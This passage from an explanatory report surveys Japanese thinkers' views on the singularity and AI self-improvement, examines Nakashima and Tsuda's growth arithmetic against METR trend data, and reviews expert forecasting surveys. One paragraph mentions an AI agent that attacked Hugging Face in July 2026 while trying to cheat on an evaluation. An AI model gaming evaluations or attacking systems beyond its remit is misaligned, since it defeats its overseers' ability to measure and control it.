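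If "understand" means having an inner grasp of meaning as well as giving the right answers, no exam could refute the claim that machines do not understand. The American philosopher John Searle argued for this claim in 1980 with a thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following a rule book for the symbols. The people outside think that someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man understands none of it. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, book and room might understand even though the man doesn't. Whichever side is right, the room's answers are excellent, so a critic who uses "understand" in this sense cannot predict that a machine will fail at a task because it doesn't understand.

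The exam results also don't refute the claim about self-improvement, but for a different reason. OpenAI's researchers made GPT-5.2 better than o1, and neither model had to improve an AI system to pass. Exam questions also have known answers, and applicants finish within hours. Someone trying to improve an AI system has to decide which questions to investigate, wait for experiments and judge the results without a marking scheme. A perfect score in mathematics makes it more believable that a machine could learn to do this, but is weak evidence that one already can.

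### Nishigaki's living things and machines

Nishigaki's argument does not depend on how well machines perform. He began as a computer engineer at Hitachi, and Hitachi introduced an interview with him from the year of AlphaGo's famous victory at Go as a calm look at the frenzy over AI. He set out his position in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and *Principles of AI* (2018). It builds on the idea of autopoiesis, or self-making, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. The steps are these:

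1. A living thing makes itself. A cell produces the membrane and enzymes that keep the cell going, and its way of working comes from its own history, without an outside designer.
2. Because it has to stay alive, some things matter to it. Sugar matters to a bacterium as food. Meaning starts here, as value for a living thing.
3. People attach words to such meanings in order to share them. A computer stores and rearranges the words without the meanings.
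4. A machine runs on rules from outside. A learning program changes its own settings, but it does so by a learning rule that people wrote, towards a goal that people chose.
5. A machine therefore has no purposes of its own. It can only extend patterns in past data, whereas a living thing can change its rules when it meets something new. It will not become an independent intelligence that surpasses people.

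NIRA's introduction to its 2015 interviews mentions a related view, that AI will never surpass people unless it has instincts. Nishigaki also thinks Westerners find the singularity plausible because Judaism and Christianity teach that a mind far above the human one created the world, which makes a superhuman intelligence seem a natural idea. He may be right about the history, but a belief that people hold for religious reasons can still turn out to be true.

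The contrast between cells and computers is real, since computers still depend on people to repair and replace them. Nishigaki's fourth step is weaker. A child did not choose the genes that make sweet things pleasant and burns painful, and these genes also act as rules for learning. Nishigaki can answer that the genes come from a long line of living things and not from a designer. But that is a difference in where the rules came from, and it does not show how much a system can achieve by following them.

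AlphaGo Zero, the program that Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, is a good test of Nishigaki's argument. Its developers gave it the rules of Go, a learning method and the goal of winning, so by Nishigaki's standard everything came from outside. Yet it surpassed human players without extending any record of the past, because it learned from games it played against itself. Nishigaki could say that real novelty lies outside closed games like Go, but he would then have to identify a kind of novelty that machines cannot handle, and experiments could test that claim.

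The agent that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 fits Nishigaki's theory better than it may appear to. It was trying to cheat on an evaluation that people had set, so its final purpose was borrowed, in his sense. But it pursued that purpose in a way its makers did not want, so a machine without purposes of its own can evidently still be hard to control.

### Whether an explosion needs understanding or purposes

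Good's argument does not require the machine to feel anything or to have any particular reason for doing the work. Natural selection produced the human brain without understanding or purposes, but it took billions of years. A fast intelligence explosion requires a way to judge which designs are worth trying before building them.

One could call that ability understanding, and in this practical sense Arai was right that understanding matters. But researchers can measure it by results. An AI system that picks promising experiments as reliably as a good scientist will speed up research by the same amount whether or not it grasps meaning in Searle's sense.

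People can supply AI systems with purposes. Suppose somebody at a laboratory typed "make a better model" every morning and AI systems did everything else. Even if the laboratory's models improved a thousandfold in a year, it could never bring about a singularity by Arai's definition, because it uses human help. Nishigaki could truthfully say that the goal had come from outside the AI systems. Good and most people living through such an improvement would call it an intelligence explosion.

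A lack of purposes might even make an explosion easier. A machine that takes its goals from people has no interest of its own to protect, so it would not refuse to build its replacement, as Good's selfish machine might. If Nishigaki's theory is correct, it removes one of the obstacles that Chalmers took most seriously, but it also means that machines would build better models only as long as people asked for them.

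Nishigaki's argument works better as a claim about speed. An instruction to build a "better" model is incomplete, because somebody has to decide whether a cleverer but less honest model counts as an improvement, or whether a surprising result deserves another month of computing time. If only people can make such choices, the machines will have to keep stopping for a decision, and progress will go no faster than people can decide, as with the film director in Inoue's example. But if an AI can work sensibly for a month on a single instruction, its users no longer set the pace, whoever's purpose it serves.

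## Hideyuki Nakashima: the claim that AI grows faster than exponentially

Hideyuki Nakashima, who has worked on AI since the 1970s, shared Arai's and Nishigaki's doubt that a singularity would come, but he expected AI to keep accelerating. In January 2018 he published *AI Accelerates, but the Singularity Will Not Come* in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. In 2025 he and Ichiro Tsuda, a mathematician who studies the brain, argued that AI systems improve as an "exponential of the exponential". These positions are compatible because even a double-exponential curve never reaches infinity, and a faster machine is not necessarily more intelligent. But the 2025 argument supports only a faster exponential, not a double exponential. Measurements up to late 2026 suggest that AI's progress has sped up, though apparently not because of denser chips.

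### What Nakashima doubted

Nakashima wrote Japan's first textbook on the logic programming language Prolog and was president of Future University Hakodate from 2004 to 2016. His 2018 article was the fourth in the lecture series "The Singularity and AI". The series title uses the English loanword for "singularity", but his title uses *tokuiten*, the Japanese word for a singular point in mathematics. The Japanese term for the technological singularity also contains this word, so readers can't tell from the title alone whether he was denying a mathematical singularity or the technological one.

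In *True AI as the Vanguard of IT*, lecture slides from January 2016, Nakashima (2016) asked whether the singularity would really come and identified two premises behind it. One is that computers will overtake the brain in processing power, as Moore's law suggests. The other, which faster chips do little to support, is that people can write a program more intelligent than themselves and that this program will then keep writing programs more intelligent than itself.

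In his slides for a University of Tokyo lecture that September, he illustrated the singularity with the curve y = 1/x, reversed so that it rises to infinity at a finite date. He then showed a chain of S-curves like Kurzweil's, which can sustain exponential growth as long as new technologies arrive but has a finite value at every date. If Nakashima still had this contrast in mind in 2018, his title means that AI can keep accelerating without reaching a singular point.

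Both sets of slides also compare computers with human ability, with and without education. Education raises the level a machine has to reach, but if computing power doubles every two years, computers need less than seven more years to match even a tenfold gain in human ability. Nakashima made a better case for education when he discussed jobs. He thought AI was good at deep, narrow expertise and people were good at combining fields, and he asked whether schools were teaching only what AI does well.

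A lecture he gave in February 2017 is harder to reconcile with the article. According to Hidetoshi Shirai's report for Chukyo University (2017), Nakashima said that hunting societies had lasted millions of years, farming societies tens of thousands, industrial societies hundreds and the information society decades. He concluded that society would reach a singularity "in the mathematical sense" within a few years. The arithmetic works if the pattern continues. If the information society lasts 30 years and each later stage lasts a tenth as long as the one before, all the later stages together take less than three and a half years. But the argument has the same weakness as Kurzweil's lists of milestones, because people divide recent history more finely. Shirai also questioned two of the durations. Nakashima may not have changed his mind between the lecture and the article, since the lecture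 was about stages of society and the article was about AI.

In the same lecture he raised an objection that bears on self-improvement. Even excellent AI systems solved problems that people had set, and none yet chose its own problems or learned about its own knowledge and reasoning. He contrasted them with the hermit crab, which treats a sea anemone as protection, a shell or food, depending on its own condition. Nishigaki thought machines could never have purposes of their own, but Nakashima treated their lack of purposes as a research problem. He wanted to combine deep learning with expectations that guide what a system looks for, as he thought the brain does.

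The gap has narrowed but has not closed. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which requires deciding what is worth measuring. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### From denser chips to larger programs

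In *The Evolution Speed of AI Systems Exceeds the Exponential*, Nakashima and Tsuda (2025) began with Kurzweil's use of Moore's law. As they described it, denser chips shorten the distance that signals travel, so computations finish sooner. They objected that this treats the program as fixed, although a denser chip can also hold a larger program. Their abstract gives this argument for a chip whose physical size stays the same:

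1. If the chip becomes N times as dense, it can store a program N times as large.
2. A program N times as large can handle more than N times as much information.
3. If each part of the chip communicates only with nearby parts, the computation also becomes √N times as fast. If signals have to cross the whole chip, the speed stays the same.
4. Graphics processors running transformers apply one operation to many numbers at once, and this requires only local communication.
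5. Speed and program complexity therefore rise together, and the overall improvement is an exponential of an exponential.

The square root comes from geometry. With four times as many components in the same area, neighbouring components are half as far apart, so a signal between them arrives in half the time. The published abstract prints the factor as "!N", which should be read as √N and not as a factorial, because the factorial of 4 is 24 and halving the distance only makes the signal arrive twice as fast.

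Nakashima and Tsuda contrasted their result with Kurzweil's, which they called merely exponential. But in his appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described evolution, including the growth of computing power, as "a doubly exponential phenomenon". Nakashima and Tsuda's abstract contains no feedback loop like the one in Kurzweil's model, so their second exponential must come from the programs.

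### Why the result is still exponential

Suppose that N doubles every two years. A program N times as large, running √N times as fast, gives an improvement of N × √N, or N^1.5, which doubles every 16 months. Over 20 years, N rises 1,024-fold and N^1.5 rises 32,768-fold. The growth of N^1.5 is still exponential, because multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so the doubling time stays at 16 months.

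The only possible source of a second exponential is the claim that a larger program handles "more than N times" as much information. That claim is plausible, because a program that compares every item with every other, as a standard transformer does with the words in a text, has four times as many pairs to work with when the number of items doubles. If the information handled rises as N², the total improvement is N^2.5, which doubles every 9.6 months. Any fixed power of N likewise gives a shorter but constant doubling time. A double exponential requires N to be in the exponent, as in 2^N. The table starts each quantity at 1 and again doubles N every two years.

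| Improvement | Doubling time | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 24 months | 32 | 1,024 |
| N^1.5 | 16 months | 181 | 32,768 |
| N^2.5 | 9.6 months | 5,793 | about 34 million |
| 2^(N − 1) | keeps shrinking | about 2.1 billion | about 9 × 10^307 |

The number of different patterns a chip's memory could hold does grow like the last row. Eight bits allow 256 patterns, 16 bits allow 65,536 and 32 bits allow about 4.3 billion. But the memory holds only one pattern at a time, and doubling the number of bits only doubles the information it stores. The number of patterns also doesn't measure how fast the chip works through them. No chip could become 10^307 times as fast, since the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

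Growth could still outpace an exponential if each doubling of N took less time than the last. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter, includes a well-known argument of this kind. In this argument, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, those years are "subjective" and pass faster on faster computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the last and growth becomes hyperbolic. This is faster than a double exponential, but only because the machines design their successors, which a denser chip running a larger program does not do by itself.

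Ryoichi Mori had made a similar complaint about Moore's law a quarter of a century earlier, without claiming a double exponential. In *Emerging Technologies for the Digital Revolution*, Mori (2000) wrote that people badly underestimated digital progress when they judged it by memory chips, whose capacity grew 1.6-fold a year. He argued that many related technologies help one another, and that together they had tripled performance every year for fifty years. That gives a total gain of about 10^24, compared with 10^10 at the memory-chip rate. He can't have meant speed alone, because the fastest computers had become only about a billion times faster. But his reasoning about growth is sound, because technologies that reinforce one another can produce a much shorter but still constant doubling time.

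### Whether denser chips are still faster

The 16-month figure also depends on chips continuing to get denser and faster together, as they did for decades. *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017) gives a 500-fold rise in typical processor clock speeds between 1982 and 2005, from 6 megahertz to 3 gigahertz. If density doubled every two years, √N rose only about 54-fold in that time, so shorter distances explain only part of the increase. Transistors also switched faster as they shrank. Chip designers gained further speed by using the extra components for registers and cache memory, as Communications of the ACM explains.

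Clock speeds then stalled, mainly because chips could not get rid of the heat. If they had kept rising with √N, the 3 gigahertz of 2005 would have become 96 gigahertz by 2025, but processors still run at a few gigahertz. Designers now add more units that work in parallel, which raises total output roughly in proportion to N rather than N^1.5.

Growth in transistor density has slowed as well. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compares Nvidia's A100 and H100 AI chips, which came out about three years apart. From the first to the second, transistor density rose by only 50 percent and the price per transistor went up. At that rate, N doubles about every five years and N^1.5 about every three and a half. Two chips are a small sample, but the comparison shows how much the calculation depends on the pace of Moore's law.

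The speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled almost as often as N^1.5 would suggest. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a doubling time of 1.43 years, or about 17 months. The match is mostly a coincidence, because Nvidia also made its chips larger, gave them more power and added circuits specialised for AI. The computing used to train leading models has grown faster than chip speed, but both trends are exponential.

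### Measured trends in what AI can do

Nakashima and Tsuda's claim was about speed, but a faster system may not be able to do anything new. The best-known measure of AI's abilities over time is METR's "time horizon", the length of task at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people first attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. Each model then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI spends on it.

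In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks and recalculated how fast the horizon was growing:

| Models released | Doubling time, old set of 170 tasks | Doubling time, new set of 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

With a plain exponential, the doubling time would be about the same in every row. A double exponential would produce the shorter times in the later rows, but so could a single rise in pace around 2024. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, but it did not report testing a double exponential.

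Future data could distinguish them. If the improvement followed 2^N and N doubled every two years, the doubling time would halve every two years, from 89 days to about 45 and then to about 22.

Some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are almost as easy as those that take 2 minutes. Beyond that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold gains.

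GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch while growth seemed to speed up. But the easy stretch cannot explain all of the rapid growth. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling about every 113 days, and all of that growth was beyond the easy stretch. The estimate is rough because METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

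The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take, and every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could be wrong too if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remained untested.

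By May 2026 the best models had become too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

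AI performance inside companies may be improving more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures on tasks that its own staff gave to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart implied. The figures cover only four months at one company, but the tasks are closer to ordinary research than METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring.

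### Whether progress is still speeding up

The best evidence that the pace has risen again comes from Anthropic's internal data, which METR examined for 11 weeks. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR found the company was improving its AI about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), at least on abilities that are easy to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The scores of unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend.

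A doubling of the pace means that growth over the whole period was faster than exponential, so Nakashima and Tsuda may have been right that AI grows faster than exponentially. But a single shift to a steeper exponential would fit the finding as well as a double exponential does. Researchers would need to see the pace rise repeatedly to tell the two apart.

The cause of the speed-up also matters for the 2025 argument, which starts from denser chips. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic was using more computing power, but METR ruled this out as the source and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The 2025 argument leaves out this kind of feedback.

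## Expert surveys and briefings to the Japanese government

The Japanese government has surveyed thousands of scientists for their forecasts about every five years since 1971. The latest survey includes an item on how to respond to a singularity, which experts ranked below items on recycling batteries and predicting floods. In June 2025, an AI researcher advised a seminar at the finance ministry's research institute to expect AI much sooner than his colleagues forecast. An international panel still puts AGI at around 2050. Such panels have recently expected AI to gain new abilities later than it did, but many earlier forecasters expected human-level AI too soon, so no simple correction works for both.

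### An item on the singularity

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of Japan's education and science ministry, surveys experts using the Delphi method, in which they answer a questionnaire, see the combined results and then answer the same questions again so that they can revise their views. NISTEP's *Outline of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2024) describes the latest survey, in which experts considered 836 items over two rounds in mid-2024, looking ahead to 2055. The science journalist Tadamichi Koiwai (2026), in *Symbiosis across Boundaries*, reported that the institute had sought the views of more than 4,700 experts. They judged how important each item was for Japan and when it would be achieved.

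For *Changes in Science and Technology Forecasts on AI*, NISTEP researchers Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025) searched every edition of the survey for items that mention AI. They found 122, including 44 from the latest edition. The table gives shortened versions of some of these, with importance scores from the paper, which does not list the expected dates.

| Item in the latest survey | Importance |
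|---|---|
| Using AI to create jobs and halve working hours | 86 |
| Preventing the spread of false information | 85 |
| Supporting policymaking | 85 |
| General-purpose AI at least as good as experts | 79 |
| Measures to respond to a singularity, in which AI surpasses people | 78 |
| AI that can explain its decisions | 76 |
| AI that forms hypotheses and tests them by experiment | 72 |

Experts took the singularity seriously enough to give this item a fairly high score, but the item is about measures to respond to it. A date for those measures would show when experts expect society to be ready, not when they expect the singularity. The item on general-purpose AI is much closer to a forecast of AGI. AI that does its own research got the lowest score in the table, although an intelligence explosion depends on that ability more than on any of the others.

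A survey can only produce forecasts about subjects its organisers think to include. Kishimoto and Tomizawa found 14 AI items in the 1992 edition, one in 2005 and none in 2010. In 2012, deep learning cut the error rate in a leading image-recognition contest from 26 to 17 percent and started the current AI boom. The number of AI items rose to 6 in 2015 and 29 in 2019. The 2010 edition may have covered related work under other names, but the pattern suggests the organisers followed AI's booms and slumps more than they anticipated them.

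About two thirds of the developments forecast in the survey's editions up to 2010 had fully or partly come about by the time assessors checked them. This is a respectable record overall, but it is weak evidence that the forecast dates were accurate, because a development can count as achieved even if it arrived years late.

Surveying experts a second time brings their answers closer together but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Yokoo and Koshiba found in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* that the second round narrowed the range of answers to roughly five years for about half the items. The median date changed for about a fifth of the items, usually moving two or three years later. If experts already predict AI advances too late, seeing one another's answers may push their predictions slightly later.

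The education and science ministry reported that 69 percent of the 6,698 people who answered the survey's first round in 2019 worked at universities and only 11 percent at companies; 85 percent were men (MEXT, 2019). University researchers may be less well placed to forecast AI than earthquakes or crops, because companies build the leading AI models and often keep their newest results private.

### The official picture of 2050

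NISTEP published its overall report in March 2026, adding scenarios and a study of the futures citizens want. According to Koiwai, the report describes a Japan in 2050 where people live alongside nature, AI and robots as partners. It calls for technology to measure the well-being of AI and robots as well as living things, and suggests deliberately stopping short of full automation to protect human creativity. The communications ministry reproduced part of this outlook in reference material from June 2026.

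People might choose this future, but the experts have not shown that it is likely. Leaving some work for humans is feasible only if AI remains under control and companies can resist the competitive pressure Vinge described.

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (2026) says in *AI Models*, a chapter of its review of computing research, that if engineers can reproduce the whole process of perceiving, reasoning, planning and acting, AI will be able to support or replace every human intellectual activity. That is close to a definition of AGI. The agency stresses that progress comes in stages, with AI first taking over parts of a task and then gradually more.

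The agency also explains why those stages have begun to merge. In the 2010s, separate groups of researchers worked on images, language and robot movement. In the 2020s, models trained on many kinds of data combined these fields, so one system can now interpret a request, plan the steps and carry them out. The agency compares such a system to an assistant or secretary with some autonomy. Its list of ten leading research topics includes AI agents and models for scientific research, as well as safety. Gradual progress in these areas is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because a feedback loop can start slowly, when AI takes over part of the research that improves AI.

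In his 2026 slides for the communications ministry, Inoue cited a more alarming scenario by the firm Citrini Research, in which AI automates most knowledge work within a few years. The result resembles the deflationary slump Inoue had warned of. The economy records output that benefits few people, which the firm calls "ghost GDP".

### Reading "ten years" as three

Shota Imai, an AI researcher who specialises in reinforcement learning, gave the talk at the finance ministry's seminar. He completed his doctorate in Yutaka Matsuo's laboratory in 2024 and then founded a company, GenesisAI. In his slides, *How Generative AI Will Change the World* (Imai, 2025), he argued that what AI researchers predict almost always happens, and almost always sooner than they expect. He advised the audience to assume three years when a researcher says ten, and to treat his own forecasts the same way.

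Imai supported the rule with examples of AI advancing faster than predicted. In 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that AI would need at least twenty years to understand the content of images, but Imai judged that it partly did so in 2015. Kurzweil expected AI to pass the Turing test by 2029, and Imai considered it passed in practice by 2024. In August 2024 Imai gave the education ministry three predictions for the next five years, and he judged that two had nearly come true within about a month. OpenAI's o1 model reached the level of people with doctorates, and the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system that automated most steps of a research project.

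His scoring is generous, and these developments look less early under stricter definitions of success. A model can match people with doctorates on test questions without being able to do their jobs, and a program that can write a research paper has not automated most digital research. Kurzweil's own bet also uses a harder version of the Turing test than most.

Imai made one exception to his rule, for robots that move as skilfully as people, which Inoue's economy without workers would need.

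At the seminar, Imai also presented finance officials with a version of Good's argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner's view was that another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would produce an AI able to do AI research and so set off an intelligence explosion. Imai thought a loop in which AI improves AI was already beginning. His example was AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that had found better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres and to design the chips that run AI. These results improved parts of AI development, but they did not show that each round of improvement would make the next one faster.

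He also told the ministry that AI's performance improves without limit, following a power law, as developers add data, computing power and model size. The Japan Science and Technology Agency describes the same "scaling law" more carefully, as an observed pattern in a model's errors during training. Under a power law, each further improvement requires a larger increase in these resources. For example, if the error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, ten times as much compute reduces the error by 11 percent, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. The law also does not predict which new abilities a lower error will bring.

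Imai used METR's measurements to forecast that AI would be able to automate tasks that take a person a month by about 2028 to 2031. Extrapolating from later data gives an earlier date, as his rule implies. If the best models could do 16-hour tasks in May 2026, the limit of METR's tests, and task length kept doubling every 131 days, they would reach a 167-hour working month in mid-2027, though this extends the trend well beyond what METR can measure.

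### Yutaka Matsuo's forecasts

Matsuo became chair of the government's AI Strategy Council in 2023, so his views have influenced policy. In a 2015 interview for NIRA, he doubted that AI would create AI and described it as a tool of society. He also compared the state of AI to that of the internet in 1995 and predicted that new companies would soon dominate AI. He thought Japan could catch up in about two years if it trained a new generation of engineers in deep learning. He argued that the Japanese language would not be a barrier because AI depended on algorithms.

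He was right about the new companies but much too optimistic about Japan. Imai told the finance ministry that between 2022 and 2024 Japan had not reached the starting line in generative AI. Its developers had about a hundredth as many specialised chips as their rivals, which he compared to fighting jets with bamboo spears. Good engineers were not enough once progress depended on huge amounts of computing power. Imai thought Japan had a better chance after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could adapt and that had apparently cost far less to train.

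Imai's list of missed forecasts includes one by "Professor M", his mentor and a leading figure in Japanese AI, who is almost certainly Matsuo. M expected AI to understand language by around 2025, but Imai thought ChatGPT had largely done so in 2022. Matsuo therefore seems to have underestimated the pace of AI progress while overestimating how quickly Japan would take part in it.

Matsuo's doubts about AI creating AI are harder to assess, since AI systems now do part of that work but people still set the purpose, as he said they would. His description of AI as a tool fits less well as AI systems make more of the decisions.

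### What international panels expect

In a 2016 survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the typical Asian respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task within 30 years, compared with 74 years for the typical North American. The Asian estimate, about 2046, is close to Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. But Asia includes China and India, so the results do not show what Japanese researchers in particular expected.

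Grace's later surveys show how quickly opinion can change. In 2022, researchers gave an even chance of such machines by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, that date had moved up to 2047. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* still reported the 2047 date after Stanford published its 2025 AI Index, when the survey answers were well over a year old.

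The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

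The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

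The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same overall chance and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20 percent chance of no AGI this century. Multiplying the medians to account for this gives, roughly, a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s.

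The panel also predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040, using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts thought it most likely that AI would matter as much as electricity. They gave an 11 percent chance to the top level, which compares AI with the rise of humans and comes closest to a singularity, while superforecasters gave it 8.5 percent. Experts and superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier both raised their expectations, superforecasters by about twice as much.

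### What the questions measure

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than differences of opinion do. Grace's 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds almost the same as outperforming people at every task. The median date for occupations was 2116, almost seventy years later than the one for tasks. Researchers may have imagined laboratory systems for one question and barbers or nurses for the other, but the two dates cannot both represent a settled view of when AI will overtake people.

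The 2026 AGI question is further complicated because it asks respondents to predict when most of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. Someone who expected AGI in 2035 but thought colleagues would take five years to accept it should answer 2040. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report after critics objected that it had treated a similar question, about the panel's future verdict, as an ordinary forecast. A footnote to the 2026 results also defines AGI differently, requiring AI to beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

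The difference between 2047 in Grace's survey and 2050 in the later panel is not good evidence that experts have grown more cautious, because different people answered different questions. Trends are more informative when the same people answer the same question, as they did on AI's effect on society.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI in 2012 and found no sign that forecasters placed it near the end of their expected lives. They were testing an idea often suggested by sceptics, that forecasters choose dates within their own lifetimes. Kurzweil, for example, hopes to live to see the singularity and would be 97 in 2045. They also found that more than a third of the predictions were for 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year the forecaster was writing in. Dates in that range are close enough to interest people but still hard to check. NISTEP's survey sets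 a similar limit by asking about roughly the next thirty years.

### How past forecasts have fared

Recent forecasts have mostly predicted specific AI abilities too late. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in 2022 AI experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system won one in July 2025. Later that year, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. A 60 percent forecast allows for an early success, but few people who gave it can have expected a solution within about a year.

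The panel made a similar mistake about METR's tests in 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best measured model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent success. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. The experts' median date for 8-hour tasks was 2030, but going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes fewer than one and a half doublings. Even at a doubling every 196 days, the slowest pace in METR's estimates of its main measure, AI would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

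Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and company heads slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected faster progress than most, yet he predicted that models would score only 32 percent on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters may have learned from such misses, since they now expect AGI and AI that can complete 8-hour tasks sooner than the experts do.

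These cases allow a rough test of Imai's rule. The last column shows how long "ten years" would have been if every forecast by that person or group had been wrong by the same proportion.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | What "ten years" became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poggio, 2014: AI understands images | at least 20 years | 1 year, in part | 6 months or less |
| Kurzweil, 1999: AI passes the Turing test | 30 years | 25 years, by Imai's scoring | 8 years |
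| Imai, 2024: AI matches people with doctorates | 5 years | 1 month, by his own scoring | 2 months |
| Experts, 2022: olympiad gold | 8 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022: olympiad gold | 13 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| Good, 1962: ultraintelligent machine | 16 years | more than 64 years | more than 40 years |

The olympiad forecasts fit the rule well, but the others range from two months to over forty years. Imai chose examples that had come true early. Good's forecast and Saito's forecast of free energy by 2025 also belong in the table. Forecasters also don't always revise their dates in the same direction. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two well-known AI forecasters, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in early 2026.

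Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about tasks with a clear score, such as mathematics problems, exams and programming, while those that proved too fast were mostly about machines that outdo people at everything or changes to the whole of society. The panel's AGI question falls between these groups. It requires no robots, but it covers every office occupation, including work that no benchmark measures, and it sets a limit on cost. Imai's rule would shorten the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 to about seven, giving a date of 2033. The recent underestimates are a good reason to take 2033 seriously, but they do not show that AI will master the last and least measurable tasks as quickly as it did mathematics.

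## Hiroaki Kitano and Sakana AI: machines that do research

Experts in Japan's foresight survey rated AI that forms and tests hypotheses fairly low in importance, but others in Japan have been trying to build it. In 2021 Hiroaki Kitano, an AI researcher and systems biologist at Sony, proposed a machine that would make Nobel-level discoveries largely by itself by 2050. The Tokyo company Sakana AI has since built a program that writes research papers and, with the University of British Columbia, another that rewrites its own code. The second program more than doubled its score on coding tests, though it improved only the software around its language model, which stayed the same. In 2026 AI solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but no known system has made a comparable discovery in a laboratory by itself.

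### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, called for AI scientists that could "win a Nobel Prize by 2050". He set two requirements:

1. The machine does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes discoveries continually.
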